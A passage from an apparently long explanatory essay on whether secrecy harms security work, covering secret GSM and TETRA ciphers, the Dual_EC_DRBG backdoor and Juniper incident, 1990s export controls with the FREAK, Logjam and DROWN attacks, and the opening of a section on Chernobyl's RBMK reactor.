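Meijer and colleagues speculate that the secret ciphers discouraged people from studying the rest of TETRA. This is plausible, since an academic who can't see the cipher can't finish the analysis and may choose another system. If so, keeping a small part of a system secret also reduces review of the public parts. But Heartbleed went unnoticed for two years in software with no secret parts, and police radios are a much more obscure subject than web servers, so TETRA's protocol might have gone unstudied anyway.

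### The products worked

GSM had more than 787.5 million customers in over 191 countries by December 2002, according to Barkan and colleagues, and later passed a billion. MIFARE Classic became the most widely used contactless card on the market, and TETRA has carried police and emergency calls for about a quarter of a century. All three were very successful products, yet they used ciphers that outsiders could break in under a second (GSM's A5/2 and the MIFARE Classic cipher) or under a minute (TETRA's TEA1).

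GSM and TETRA are weaker evidence than they seem that secrecy damages safety work more than product work, because the two kinds of work were not done under the same conditions. The protocols were public and only the cryptography was secret, so engineers did most of the product work in the open while security analysts had to work on the secret part.

It is better to compare only the work on the cipher itself. The product work is making equipment from different manufacturers encrypt and decrypt compatibly, and the manufacturers managed this under non-disclosure agreements. This was possible because the owner of a secret cipher can give engineers test vectors, which are sample inputs with the correct outputs. If the outputs match, the engineer has implemented the cipher correctly. Beierle and colleagues used test vectors they found online to confirm that their anonymous source had given them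 the real GEA-1. A correct implementation of TEA1 is still weak because its design is weak, and engineers have no similar check for whether a cipher is secure.

The secret designs of MIFARE and COMP128 each passed their product tests but failed security analysis, as the claim predicts. TEA1 and GEA-1 fit this pattern only superficially, because their designers met both the product requirement and a security requirement that someone had deliberately set low. Those two ciphers show that secrecy lets an owner sell less protection than the customer thinks.

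Publishing the flaws didn't fix them quickly either. GSM's replacement cipher A5/3 had been available since 2002, but no major operator had switched to it by 2010, which Nohl blamed on significant roll-out costs. ETSI banned GEA-1 in 2013, two years after Nohl and a colleague broke it live on stage in under 15 minutes. Yet Beierle and colleagues listed six phones released between 2016 and 2018, including an iPhone 8 and a Samsung Galaxy S9, and all six still supported it. An open cipher with the same flaw would have been just as expensive to remove. But open review can find the flaw before manufacturers build a billion devices, as it did for the weak AES candidates.

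### Did secrecy buy time?

Owners of secret ciphers can reply that the ciphers worked for a long time. Outsiders took about 14 years to publicly break MIFARE Classic and more than 25 to break TEA1. Extracting the TETRA ciphers was also hard. Meijer and colleagues took over the radio's main processor through a programming error, found that its memory protection was switched off, and used that to control a second processor. The ciphers were still encrypted inside a protected area, so the team made thousands of decryption requests and worked out the key to that area from tiny differences in how long each took. Few car thieves or drug dealers could have done this in the late 1990s, and a city saves a lot of money if nobody can clone its travel cards for 14 years.

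The value of this delay depends on who the attackers are. ETSI gave the TETRA ciphers to approved manufacturers around the world, any of which a foreign agency could have hacked or bribed. Meijer and colleagues think hostile states probably had the specification. They also argue that the legal restrictions hindered scientists considerably more than criminals and spies, who are willing to break a licence agreement. In Anderson's model, secrecy makes no difference if it slows attackers and defenders by the same factor. If it slows defenders by a factor of λ_d and attackers by only λ_a, the chance of failure becomes (λ_d/λ_a)K/t. An agreement that slowed friendly researchers tenfold and foreign agencies twofold would therefore make a successful attack five times as likely.

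Murgatroyd said he knew of no attacks on TETRA. Zetter replied that an intelligence agency wouldn't announce one, and Murgatroyd agreed. Listening to radio traffic and decrypting it leaves no trace on the network, so we should expect to hear of few attacks even if there were thousands. A criminal who cloned travel cards on a large scale would be easier to notice, so the argument from delay is more convincing for MIFARE than for police radios.

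A strong published cipher could also have provided the delay. The US government published DES in 1977, and nobody publicly recovered a key by trying them all until 1997. ETSI couldn't easily have exported anything that strong in the 1990s, and NXP's cheap chip had little room for it, so secrecy may have been the best they could do within those limits. The limits explain why the ciphers were weak, but they don't show that secrecy was a good substitute for strength.

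After the break, Murgatroyd told Zetter that ETSI was keeping the three replacement ciphers private because governments strongly recommended it. He said that ETSI could publish them if it chose, and that he didn't know why it hadn't. In November 2023, a few months after the interview, ETSI announced that it would publish all the TETRA ciphers, including the new ones.

### Secret ciphers that held up

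A list of famous failures leaves out the secret ciphers that nobody broke, so it is poor evidence of how often secret design fails. Counting every cipher in a family partly corrects for this. Outsiders who extracted the GSM and TETRA ciphers got the strong ones along with the weak ones, so a cipher didn't have to fail to be counted. Seven ciphers from these systems have become public this way: A5/1, A5/2, GEA-1, GEA-2, TEA1, TEA2 and TEA3. A5/2, GEA-1 and TEA1 are extremely weak, and the evidence suggests that all three were weakened on purpose. A5/1 was broken mainly because of its short key.

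GEA-2, the successor to GEA-1, is harder to judge. Beierle and colleagues found no deliberate weakness in it, but they found an attack that cut the work of breaking it from 2^64 to about 2^45, a factor of roughly half a million. It needs 1,600 bytes of known data and would have taken about four months on their computer. Even so, they judged GEA-2 no longer secure enough, and Ruhr University Bochum (2021) reported that ETSI had decided smartphones should stop supporting it.

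TEA2 and TEA3 have no known practical break. Meijer and colleagues noticed something strange in TEA3's S-box, a table the cipher uses to replace one value with another. One cryptographer told Zetter that it "absolutely reeks of a deliberate backdoor" and expected a published attack within a year. Gregor Leander, one of the researchers who broke GEA-1, examined the table with his team and thought it was very poorly made, but could see no way to exploit it. British government cryptographers had told Murgatroyd the same, but Zetter found their opinion less reassuring than Leander's.

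ETSI's experts have a fairly good record when they tried to make a strong cipher and could use a long enough key. The clearest unnoticed mistakes came from a card manufacturer and from the sample procedure that phone operators copied. SKIPJACK, the secret American cipher, also held up well after publication. This suggests that the harm from a lack of outside review depends heavily on the insiders' skill, although seven ciphers from one standards body are a very small sample. TEA2 and TEA3 have been public only since 2023, whereas Rainbow and SIKE both survived more than a decade of open study before someone broke them.

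## How did outsiders find the Dual_EC_DRBG backdoor, and why did it survive?

GEA-1 and TEA1 stayed in use for decades partly because outsiders couldn't see how they worked, but the design of Dual_EC_DRBG (Dual EC) was public. Dual EC is a random-number generator that the US National Security Agency (NSA) supplied for a June 2006 NIST standard. In August 2007, two Microsoft researchers showed publicly that it could contain a backdoor, which is a weakness that a maker plants for its own exclusive use. NIST did not advise people to stop using Dual EC until September 2013.

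### Why encryption needs unpredictable numbers

Two computers need random numbers to set up an encrypted connection. Some of these become secret keys, while the computers send others over the network unencrypted, as labels that must never repeat. The same generator often produces both kinds.

A computer gathers a little randomness from unpredictable physical events and then calculates a long stream of random-looking numbers from it, as Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015) explain in *Dual EC*. The generator holds a secret number called its state. For each request, it calculates an output from the state and then replaces the state with a new one. It adds no new randomness along the way, so anyone who learns the state can calculate every later output, including any used as encryption keys. Even an excellent cipher gives no protection against an attacker who has the key. A safe generator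 must therefore make it practically impossible to calculate the state from a public output.

### How the backdoor works

Dual EC is supposed to achieve this with an elliptic curve, whose points can be added to give other points on the curve. Multiplying a point Q by a whole number s means adding Q to itself s times. A computer can do this quickly even if s has 77 digits. But recovering s from Q and sQ would take about 2^128 steps by the best public method, far more than any computer can perform.

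The standard specifies two points, P and Q. The state s is a 256-bit number, and each round has two steps:

1. Calculate sQ, take its horizontal coordinate, drop 16 of the 256 bits, and release the other 240 as output.
2. Calculate sP, and use its horizontal coordinate as the new state.

Some number d always satisfies P = dQ. An attacker who knows d and sees the point sQ can multiply that point by d to get d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP, and the horizontal coordinate of sP is the next state. For example, if d is 5 and the state is 7, the attacker sees 7Q and calculates 5 × 7Q = 35Q. Since P = 5Q, this is the same point as 7P, so the attacker has the next state without learning the old one.

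The 16 missing bits do little to stop the attacker, who can try all 2^16 possible values. *On the Practical Exploitability of Dual EC in TLS Implementations* (Checkoway, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2014) points out that about half of these candidates don't correspond to any point on the curve. Each of the others corresponds to two mirror-image points that lead to the same next state, so only about 2^15 candidates need testing. For each one, the attacker calculates what the generator would produce next and compares it with the actual output.

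The backdoor works only for someone who knows d. P was the curve's usual starting point, and whoever chose Q could have picked a secret number and used it to calculate Q from P, which would also have given them d. They could instead have generated Q safely by putting arbitrary text through a public hash function and using the result as one of Q's coordinates. Then even they would not have known d, and anyone could have repeated the calculation to check.

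### What people knew before the standard

Dual EC first appeared in a draft from a committee that writes US financial industry standards. NIST had members on the committee and developed its own standard in parallel. In October 2004 John Kelsey, a NIST cryptographer, asked Don Johnson, who had presented the algorithm at a workshop that summer, where Q came from. Johnson replied that Q was in essence the public key for some random private key. He added that Q could be generated in another way, but that the NSA had "kyboshed this idea" and he wasn't allowed to discuss it publicly. An attacker needs that private key to use the backdoor. Kelsey wrote in 2014 that he "didn't catch why this was significant then".

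Dan Brown and Scott Vanstone, of the Canadian company Certicom, had worked out the backdoor by January 2005, when they applied for a patent on using it and on avoiding it. According to Kelsey, Niels Ferguson of Microsoft reported the same attack to the committee that year. The NSA answered that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way" and wanted existing devices that used them to qualify for government certification. NIST responded by adding an appendix on how users could generate their own points, but recommended against doing so, and products with other points couldn't be certified under the standard.

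In March 2006 the Norwegian mathematician Kristian Gjøsteen reported a separate problem, a measurable bias in the generator's output. Berry Schoenmakers and Andrey Sidorenko, at Eindhoven, improved his attack in May and called the generator insecure. Gjøsteen considered the practical effect modest, but a generator's main purpose is to produce random numbers, and these weren't quite random. The obvious repair was to release far fewer bits in each round. Bernstein and colleagues note that this would also have closed the backdoor, which nobody had yet announced. If Dual EC had dropped 128 bits instead of 16, an attacker with d would have faced about 2^128 candidates. The NSA said the repair was unnecessary and NIST accepted this, according to the computer scientist Edward Felten's assessment in *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), a report by NIST's Visiting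 Committee on Advanced Technology.

NIST published the standard in June 2006 with the bias intact. A month later, the World Intellectual Property Organization put Certicom's patent application online, which clearly explained the backdoor. Almost nobody noticed until December 2013. Brown said later that he had used the patent to make the possibility public "at first quietly", and had expected the standards bodies to withdraw the points once others publicized it more.

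### Why the warning of 2007 was not enough

Ferguson and his colleague Dan Shumow gave their talk in an evening session of short presentations at a cryptography conference in August 2007. They explained how someone who had generated P and Q could predict the output, and said they weren't accusing NIST of planting a backdoor. That November, Schneier told readers of *Wired* not to use Dual EC under any circumstances. NIST wrote to him that it had no evidence that anyone had, or would ever have, the secret numbers, so it wasn't withdrawing the algorithm.

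Outsiders had proved from the public algorithm that a backdoor was possible, but the origin of Q was secret. To show that somebody actually held the key, they would have needed to solve the discrete logarithm problem or see the NSA's records. NIST was asking for evidence that the critics could not get. It could also have asked the NSA to show that Q was safe, which would have been easy if the NSA had generated Q openly.

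By the end of 2007 academic cryptographers considered Dual EC dead. Even after optimisation, it took about a hundred times as long as the standard's other generators. Yet it was the default in BSAFE, an encryption library that RSA Security sold to other manufacturers. More than 50 certified products included Dual EC, though many also offered another generator. Buyers generally had no reason to know which generator a product used.

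In September 2013 the *New York Times* reported that NSA documents leaked by the former contractor Edward Snowden appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness the two Microsoft cryptographers found. The article didn't name Dual EC, but its description fits nothing else. NIST immediately advised against using the algorithm. In December, Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA Security $10 million in a deal that made Dual EC the default in BSAFE. RSA's chairman replied that the federal government and its suppliers made up much of the company's remaining market, and that the default helped the company meet certification requirements.

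Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, gave a more innocent account in 2014, saying that the agency wanted Dual EC for itself and expected nobody else to use something so ugly and slow. That might explain why the NSA wanted its own points in the standard, but not why it would pay a company to make the generator a default or forbid discussion of a safer Q. Felten judged it "highly likely" that the backdoor was real. Nobody has published d, so the evidence still comes from documents and circumstances rather than mathematics.

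In April 2014, NIST removed Dual EC from its draft revision of the standard, citing its own evaluation and the lack of public confidence (NIST, 2014). It finished the revision in June 2015, nine years after the standard first appeared and almost eight after Shumow and Ferguson's talk (*NIST revises key computer security publication on random number generation*, 2015).

### Could anyone use it in practice?

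Shumow and Ferguson had assumed an attacker who sees plenty of output, but real connections reveal less. In TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic, a server starts by sending 28 random bytes unencrypted, two fewer than one round of Dual EC produces. It then uses more output from the same generator to make the secret key. Checkoway and colleagues used a 16-processor cluster to test whether an eavesdropper could recover the key from the visible bytes in four TLS libraries. They didn't know the d for the official points, so they replaced the points with their own.

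| Library | Dual EC the default? | Guesses needed to recover the state | Longest time |
|---|---|---|---|
| BSAFE for C | Yes | About 2^16 | 2.4 seconds |
| BSAFE for Java | Yes | About 2^32 | 64 minutes |
| Windows SChannel | No | 2^32 to 2^34 | 63 to 183 minutes |
| OpenSSL, after a repair | No | About 2^16, plus guesses at extra input | About 1 second to 83 minutes, or longer |

The attack on BSAFE for C was so quick because the library saved unused bytes from one request for the next, which let the attacker see a whole block of output. The certified version of OpenSSL failed its own self-test whenever someone switched Dual EC on, so it needed a repair before the attack could work. Apparently nobody had reported this failure, so probably nobody was using Dual EC in that version. OpenSSL also mixed extra information into the state, such as the time in microseconds, which the attacker had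 to guess.

These were worst-case times on modest equipment, and the attacks are easy to split among more processors. Bernstein and colleagues estimate that about 1,000 processors would finish most of them within a minute. An agency with d could also record traffic and decrypt it years later. In May 2014, George challenged critics to generate their own points and recover the state in real life, saying that no one had done it yet, but Checkoway and colleagues had posted their results the month before.

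Two later changes would have made the backdoor easier to exploit. In the original standard, mixing in extra input often defeated the backdoor, even if the attacker could guess the input. A revision in March 2007 removed this obstacle by updating the state once more after each request. The official reason was to protect earlier outputs if somebody stole the state, though Bernstein and colleagues describe a simpler way to do that. Then in 2008 an NSA employee co-wrote a proposal called Extended Random, which would have made computers using TLS send more random bytes unencrypted. That would have reduced the attack from about 2^31 steps to 2^15. The proposal never became a standard, but BSAFE included it as an option. Neither change proves bad intent, since each had a stated purpose, but both reasons look weak and both changes helped the same attacker.

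### Someone changes the lock

In December 2015 Juniper Networks announced that it had found unauthorised code in ScreenOS, the software that runs its NetScreen firewalls. Companies and government agencies used these devices to encrypt traffic between their offices. One of the unauthorised changes had replaced Juniper's value for Q.

In *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* (2018; earlier version 2016), Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues reconstructed what had happened from dozens of old releases. Juniper had added Dual EC in 2008, using its own Q instead of the NSA's. In 2013 the company said the device was safe because it used its own points and because Dual EC only fed a second generator, which produced the final output.

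The second generator never ran in the default configuration. The two routines shared a counter, and the first routine set it to 32. The loop that was supposed to run the second generator stopped once the counter passed 31, so it exited immediately and the device sent out raw Dual EC output. The same 2008 release lengthened the random values that the device sent unencrypted from 20 bytes to 32. With 20 bytes, an attacker could not feasibly have guessed the other 96 bits of the coordinate. The longer values revealed 30 bytes of one coordinate and left only 2^16 candidates.

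In about August 2012, somebody who could edit Juniper's source code changed Q. Anyone who knew the new d could now read the traffic, and the intruder presumably knew it. To test the attack, Checkoway and colleagues bought a NetScreen device, installed their own Q and made connections in three configurations. They decrypted all three from the recorded traffic alone.

Juniper's first fix was to put its old Q back. It promised to remove Dual EC only after the press reported the researchers' findings, and it has never explained how it generated that Q. A laboratory had certified ScreenOS without noticing that the second generator didn't run. The mistake was hard to see, and several experienced researchers who suspected a bug in that routine missed it before one of them, Willem Pinckaers, noticed the shared counter.

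The Juniper case weakens the argument, sometimes made by supporters of government backdoors, that a backdoor can be safe if only the right agency has the key. The intruder didn't need to steal a key, because replacing Q was enough. Someone who can edit source code could also add a different weakness, and someone did add a fixed administrator password to ScreenOS. Researchers found the password quickly once they looked, but the output with the new Q appeared exactly as random as before, so no test of the device from outside could have revealed the change.

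### What NIST changed

In 2014 NIST asked its advisory committee to review how it develops cryptographic standards, and the committee appointed seven outside experts, including Felten. The experts didn't conclude that NIST had knowingly helped plant a backdoor. Felten thought NIST's staff had honestly believed there wasn't one, but had deferred to the NSA when they should have judged for themselves. NIST told the panel it had asked itself whether it thought the algorithm had a trapdoor, when it should have asked whether to include an algorithm that could have one.

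Part of the problem was that NIST's staff lacked expertise in Dual EC and had concentrated on the generators they understood better. In an internal draft, Kelsey marked his section on Dual EC as "the limit of my competence" and asked for help from Johnson, another colleague or "one of the NSA guys", so the people best able to check the NSA's mathematics for NIST included the NSA's own staff.

NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology recommended that NIST hire more cryptographers, work more with academics and run open competitions where appropriate. NIST had run one for AES before work on Dual EC began, so it knew of a better method and hadn't used it. The committee also said that NIST must be able to assess the NSA's advice and reject it. The law still required NIST to consult the NSA, but NIST told the committee that its standards would now acknowledge everything the NSA contributed.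 None of the documents published with Dual EC seems to have identified the NSA as its source.

NIST (2015) reported that it had changed its processes and investments in response. It also wrote down its procedure for the first time, in a February 2014 draft that became Regenscheid's *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2016). These changes address the right problem, but a written procedure is only useful if NIST has staff who are willing and able to say no to the NSA.

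### For or against openness?

Publishing the algorithm helped people find the flaw, because they could see how a backdoor would work without the NSA's records. Brown and Vanstone at Certicom worked this out within seven months of the first public draft, and Shumow and Ferguson gave a public talk on it about three years after that draft. Outsiders took more than 25 years to expose the weakness in TEA1, a secret algorithm. Experts who followed the debate and could choose their own generator had good reason to avoid Dual EC from 2007, six years before the leaks.

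Openness helped everybody else much less. NIST already knew about the possible backdoor in 2005, so a faster discovery by outsiders probably wouldn't have changed the standard. The critics couldn't withdraw it, and most customers with power over their suppliers didn't know there was a problem. As with OpenSSL, people could act on what was published, but nothing required them to.

Secrecy made the backdoor harder to correct. The NSA withheld the origin of Q and stopped Johnson from discussing an alternative, and its contract with RSA Security stayed hidden until 2013. The review was only partly public, since NIST took the 2004 draft offline after its workshop and people had to buy the financial industry's standard to read it. If the NSA had been required to show how it generated Q, the argument could have ended in 2005. But secrecy doesn't fully explain why the backdoor survived, because NIST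 knew enough by 2005 to leave the algorithm out.

The case gives some support to the claim that secrecy harms safety work more than product work. An engineer needed only the values of P and Q to build a working generator, while a security analyst also needed to know where Q came from. Keeping its origin secret didn't hinder the engineers, but it prevented analysts from reaching a conclusion about the generator's security. But the NSA chose what to withhold, most likely to have this effect. A programme that keeps its work secret for ordinary military reasons also hides facts from its engineers, so the harm is less likely to fall so heavily on safety work.

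## What did the export controls of the 1990s do to later security?

The American export rules of the 1990s weakened encryption through public limits on the strength of exported products, whereas the apparent backdoor in Dual EC depended on hiding where a number came from. The government lifted most of these rules in 2000, but in 2015 and 2016 researchers found that leftovers from them still endangered connections to as many as a third of the web's encrypted servers.

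### Encryption as a munition

Until the end of 1996, the State Department controlled most encryption exports under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, which also cover missiles and tanks. The regulations' Munitions List included ordinary software that could keep a message secret, with exceptions for uses such as cash machines. A company needed a licence to sell such software abroad, and the NSA advised on which licences to grant. In 1992 the software industry negotiated faster approval for products with short keys, and "export-grade" came to mean encryption weak enough to qualify.

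A secure web connection uses two kinds of key. Both computers share a symmetric key, which encrypts the traffic. The export limit for this key was 40 bits. The computers usually agreed on it using a public-key method called RSA. An RSA public key contains the product of two large secret primes, and anyone who can factor the product can calculate the private key. Export-grade RSA limited the product to 512 bits, or about 155 digits. RSA keys have to be much longer than symmetric keys to be equally strong, because factoring has shortcuts, while attacking a good symmetric cipher means trying the possible keys one by one.

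In 1995 Netscape, maker of the leading web browser, developed SSL, the forerunner of TLS. It released a browser with 128-bit keys for Americans and one with 40-bit keys for most foreigners. In the export mode of SSLv2, the browser still made a 128-bit key but sent 88 of the bits unencrypted. Many Americans used the weak browser too, because until mid-1996 Netscape didn't offer the strong one for download.

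An American shop that wanted foreign customers needed a server that could handle both strong and weak encryption. Each connection therefore began with a negotiation in which the browser listed the modes it supported and the server picked one. If the negotiation worked properly, two modern computers would always use strong encryption, and the weak modes left in the software would do them no harm.

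### Bernstein and the end of the controls

The rules also applied to people who weren't selling anything. Posting source code on the internet counted as exporting it, since foreigners could download it. In 1994 the State Department decided that people could freely export Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography*, but not a floppy disk containing source code printed in the book.

Daniel Bernstein, who later co-wrote the account of Dual EC, encountered these rules as a graduate student at Berkeley. He had written Snuffle, a program that turned a hash function, which scrambles data without a key, into a cipher. Hash functions didn't need an export licence, but the State Department told him that Snuffle did. He sued in 1995. In 1996 a federal judge ruled that source code is speech protected by the US Constitution, and in December of that year she found the licensing scheme unconstitutional.

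In the same month the government moved non-military encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department. Commerce kept the restrictions on posting source code, so Bernstein continued his case. He won again in 1997, and an appeals panel agreed with him two to one in May 1999. The appeals court then withdrew that opinion so a larger group of judges could rehear the case, but the government changed the rules first. The case ended in 2003 without a final ruling on the question.

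With the 1996 transfer, the government allowed companies to export 56-bit encryption for two years if they promised to develop a way for the authorities to recover keys, an aim it had already pursued with its Clipper chip. The rules of January 2000 relaxed the controls much further. After a single technical review, companies could sell retail products with keys of any length to most of the world, and programmers could post open-source encryption if they notified the government. Bernstein's victories probably contributed to this change, but software companies had also lobbied hard against the controls, and the effects of the two are difficult to separate.

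### The government's case

The NSA collects intelligence from foreign communications, and widespread strong encryption would reduce what it could learn about hostile states, terrorists and arms dealers. Officials knew that a determined foreign government could get a strong cipher anyway, but most people use whatever comes with their software, and American companies made much of the world's software. According to Virus Bulletin's *FREAK attack takes HTTPS connections back to 1990s security* (2015), ciphers such as 512-bit RSA were supposed to be strong enough for everyday use but weak enough for the US government to break. This was a reasonable aim for an intelligence agency, and even delaying strong encryption by a few years could have been worthwhile.

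The public can't check how much intelligence the controls produced. The rules were public, but the evidence for them was partly secret. President Clinton's order of November 1996 said that encryption exports could harm national security even when similar foreign products were available, and that the government couldn't disclose the facts about foreign availability, or let a court review them, without putting classified information at risk.

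The best independent assessment probably came from a National Research Council committee, most of whose members had security clearances. It reported in 1996 that the controls had slowed the spread of strong encryption abroad but had also made it less available in products in the United States. The committee recommended relaxing the controls gradually rather than abolishing them.

The 40-bit limit stopped only casual eavesdroppers. In August 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, found the key to an export-grade Netscape session in eight days, using about 120 workstations and a few larger computers. RSA keys at the 512-bit limit resisted attack for longer. Breaking one in the mid-1990s would have cost a few million dollars, which was within the means of a government but not of an ordinary criminal.

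### How weak modes endangered people who never chose them

By 2015 no mainstream browser would ask for an export-grade connection, but many servers still accepted one. Karthikeyan Bhargavan and colleagues at the French research institute INRIA and elsewhere found a way to make ordinary browsers use one without asking. They named the attack FREAK, for "Factoring RSA Export Keys". As Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues (2017) explain in *A Messy State of the Union*, it requires an attacker who can intercept and change messages between the browser and the server:

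1. The browser asks for ordinary RSA. The attacker changes the request to export-grade RSA and passes it on.
2. The server replies with a temporary 512-bit key, signed with its real long-term key.
3. The browser didn't ask for a temporary key and should reject it. Because of a programming mistake, many browsers accepted it instead.
4. The attacker factors the 512-bit key, and can then read and alter everything the two computers send.

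Generating a new export key for each visitor was slow, so many servers reused the same one for days. The attacker could copy the key, factor it in hours and then use it until the server replaced it. The mistake affected Safari, Internet Explorer, Chrome and most mobile browsers. More than 25% of encrypted web servers still supported export-grade RSA, and the vulnerable sites included the NSA's.

*A Messy State of the Union* attributes the mistake to how programmers combined the protocol's modes. Each mode has its own correct sequence of messages, but programmers are tempted to reuse tested code and accept any message that is valid in at least one mode. The temporary key was valid in export mode, so code for handling it already existed. Without the export rules, there would have been no weak RSA key for this particular mistake to let in.

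Two months later, Bhargavan and another group announced Logjam, an attack on Diffie-Hellman, a different way of agreeing on a key. Each computer raises a public number to a secret power and sends the remainder after dividing by a public prime, which export mode limited to 512 bits. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2019) describes a gap in the protocol itself. The server signs its prime, but the signature doesn't cover which mode it has chosen. An attacker can therefore request export mode from the server and present the short prime to the browser as if it were an ordinary one. Even a browser that followed the standard would be vulnerable unless it refused short primes.

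Most of the work in breaking Diffie-Hellman depends only on the prime, and 92% of the popular sites that supported the export mode used one of just two primes. One of them was built into many versions of the Apache web server. Adrian and colleagues took a week to do the calculations for each prime and could then break an individual connection in about 70 seconds. Browsers normally give up before then, but an attacker could keep Firefox waiting indefinitely by sending it harmless warnings.

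The DROWN attack, announced in March 2016, used 40-bit export keys and the obsolete SSLv2 protocol to decrypt modern connections (Aviram, Schinzel and colleagues, *DROWN*, 2016). The attacker records ordinary connections, takes an encrypted message from one, alters it slightly and sends it to a server that still accepts SSLv2 and uses the same RSA key. The server decrypts the message and uses the result as a key for its reply. In export mode only 40 bits of that key are secret, so the attacker can try every possible value and learn something about what the server decrypted. At the speed Aviram and colleagues report, a $400 graphics card could do this in about 36 minutes. After some 40,000 connections to the server, the attacker can decrypt about one in a thousand recorded sessions.

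The victim's browser never uses SSLv2, and the website's own server might not have supported it either. Only 17% of web servers supported SSLv2, but 33% were vulnerable. The other vulnerable servers shared an RSA key with a machine that supported it, often an email server. Turning off the weak ciphers didn't always help, since a bug in OpenSSL let an attacker select export modes that the operator had disabled.

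| Attack | Export-grade weakness | What let attackers reach it | Popular sites affected | Wider share | Work needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FREAK, March 2015 | 512-bit RSA | Programming mistake in browsers | About 10% | More than 25% of web servers supported the mode | A few hours for each server key |
| Logjam, May 2015 | 512-bit Diffie-Hellman | Gap in the protocol | 8.4% | 3.4% of servers with trusted certificates | A week for each prime, then about 70 seconds for each connection |
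| DROWN, March 2016 | 40-bit symmetric keys | Old protocol and shared RSA keys | 25% | 33% of web servers | Under 8 hours and $440 |

The 10% figure for FREAK comes from the cryptographer Nadia Heninger's slides, *The legacy of export-grade cryptography in the 21st century*. Popular sites did better than average against FREAK and DROWN, probably because large companies update their servers more often. Popular sites did worse than average against Logjam, possibly because many smaller servers didn't support Diffie-Hellman at all.

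### The falling price of a 512-bit key

In 1995 only governments and very rich organisations could break a 512-bit RSA key. Academics first publicly factored one in 1999, the year before the controls ended, and it took a large team seven months. In 2009 a hobbyist, Benjamin Moody, factored the key that protected the software on a Texas Instruments calculator, using one computer for two and a half months. By 2012 one rented Amazon machine could factor a 512-bit key in 72 hours. In 2015 Heninger reduced this to seven hours by renting a cluster for about $100. *Factoring as a Service*, by Heninger, Luke Valenta and others, then cut the time to under four hours and the cost to $75.

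*The New South Wales iVote System* (2015) describes a weakness in the website that about 280,000 people used to vote in the Australian state's March 2015 election. The site loaded code from an outside server that collected visitor statistics and accepted export-grade RSA. An attacker could have used FREAK to replace that code and interfere with votes, though nobody has shown that anyone did. Researchers disclosed FREAK less than two weeks before voting started. Voters had no reason to know about a 1990s American rule, or that the site relied on the outside server.

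Some weak modes have disappeared faster than others. Threatpost reported after DROWN that only about 1% of servers still supported export-grade Diffie-Hellman. SSLv2 was harder to remove, because it might be running on a forgotten machine in another country. *Support of SSL 2.0 on web servers in 2024* (Kopriva, 2024) cites a count of about 450,000 web servers that still supported it a year earlier. *Mind the Gap*, a survey from July 2026, still checks websites for FREAK and Logjam, among other weaknesses.

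Old cryptography also stays in use when no government has asked for it. Adrian and colleagues estimated that an agency that could do the calculations for one common 1024-bit prime could passively read connections to 18% of popular sites. They put the cost of suitable hardware at roughly $13 million. The 18% is more than twice the share exposed to Logjam, and export rules did not cause this weakness. Software companies also had 15 years after 2000 to delete the export modes. The government created those weak modes, but it seems unfair to blame the government alone for how long they lasted.

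### Was this a case about secrecy?

The export controls of the 1990s capped the strength of products and restricted the spread of tools, but for the most part they didn't hide flaws. Netscape's browser displayed a key with one tooth for weak encryption and two for strong. Export limits also seem to have influenced the ciphers A5/2, GEA-1 and TEA1, whose buyers had no such warning.

The restrictions on source code came closer to secrecy, because they interfered with people examining and repairing each other's work. FreeS/WAN, a free program for encrypting internet traffic, was developed outside the United States and refused code from Americans so that the export rules wouldn't apply to it. Americans could describe a bug but couldn't contribute the repair. The refusal affected new features as much as security fixes, so it is evidence that restrictions slow all work, not that they slow safety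 work more.

The case is better evidence about restrictions aimed at adversaries. The limits were meant to keep foreign traffic readable, but they left weak modes in software that Americans used, and those modes remained dangerous for about 15 years after the government abandoned the policy. The NSA also lost its advantage as computers became faster, because others could then break the short keys too.

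### Commerce grew anyway

The controls seem to have done little harm to online shopping. Online retail barely existed in late 1994, but the US Census Bureau's first estimate of its sales was $5.3 billion for the last three months of 1999, or 0.64% of all retail sales. American shoppers could use 128-bit encryption, and US law limited their losses from credit card fraud to $50. From 1997 the government also let approved banks use strong encryption with customers who had export browsers. Software companies complained of lost foreign sales and the cost of making two versions, but there is no reliable total for either.

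The security damage is much harder to measure. There are no publicly confirmed thefts using FREAK, Logjam or DROWN, and the cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Dark Reading's *FREAK Out*, conceded that FREAK probably wouldn't affect most people much. However, Baker (2014) passed on a report that a hacking group called Darkhotel had factored 512-bit keys to forge certificates, which computers use to verify identities. Those were ordinary certificates and didn't involve export modes, but a group that could factor such keys could also have carried out FREAK if it had known about the browser mistake.

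The sales figures show that export-grade encryption was good enough for selling things. We can infer very little from them about how many people were exposed, because victims of eavesdropping rarely notice it.

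## What did Soviet designers know about the RBMK before Chernobyl, and whom did they tell?

The RBMK's designers had known for years about the two faults that most analysts now blame for the explosion of the fourth reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, on 26 April 1986. The explosion, unlike the breaking of a cipher, could not be hidden, and investigators later found the evidence in the designers' papers. The fullest collection of this evidence is the International Atomic Energy Agency's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), which specialists call INSAG-7 after the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the agency's head. INSAG-7 reprints two Soviet reports from 1991. A commission under N. A. Shteynberg wrote one for the Soviet nuclear regulator. The directors of the institutes behind the reactor helped write the other. They had every reason to play down the reactor's faults,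 but they named both.

### Two faults

The RBMK was a Soviet reactor for large power stations. Its core was a stack of graphite 7 m high and 11.8 m across, and Chernobyl's Unit 4 had 1,660 vertical channels for uranium fuel. Water flowed up the channels and boiled. The graphite slowed the neutrons, which made them much better at splitting uranium. The water cooled the fuel but also absorbed some neutrons.

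In most Western power reactors, water slows the neutrons that sustain the chain reaction, so the reaction stops if the water is lost. In an RBMK, graphite slowed the neutrons and stayed in place when the water boiled, while the steam absorbed far fewer neutrons than the water it replaced. More boiling could therefore speed up the chain reaction, which produced more heat and more boiling.

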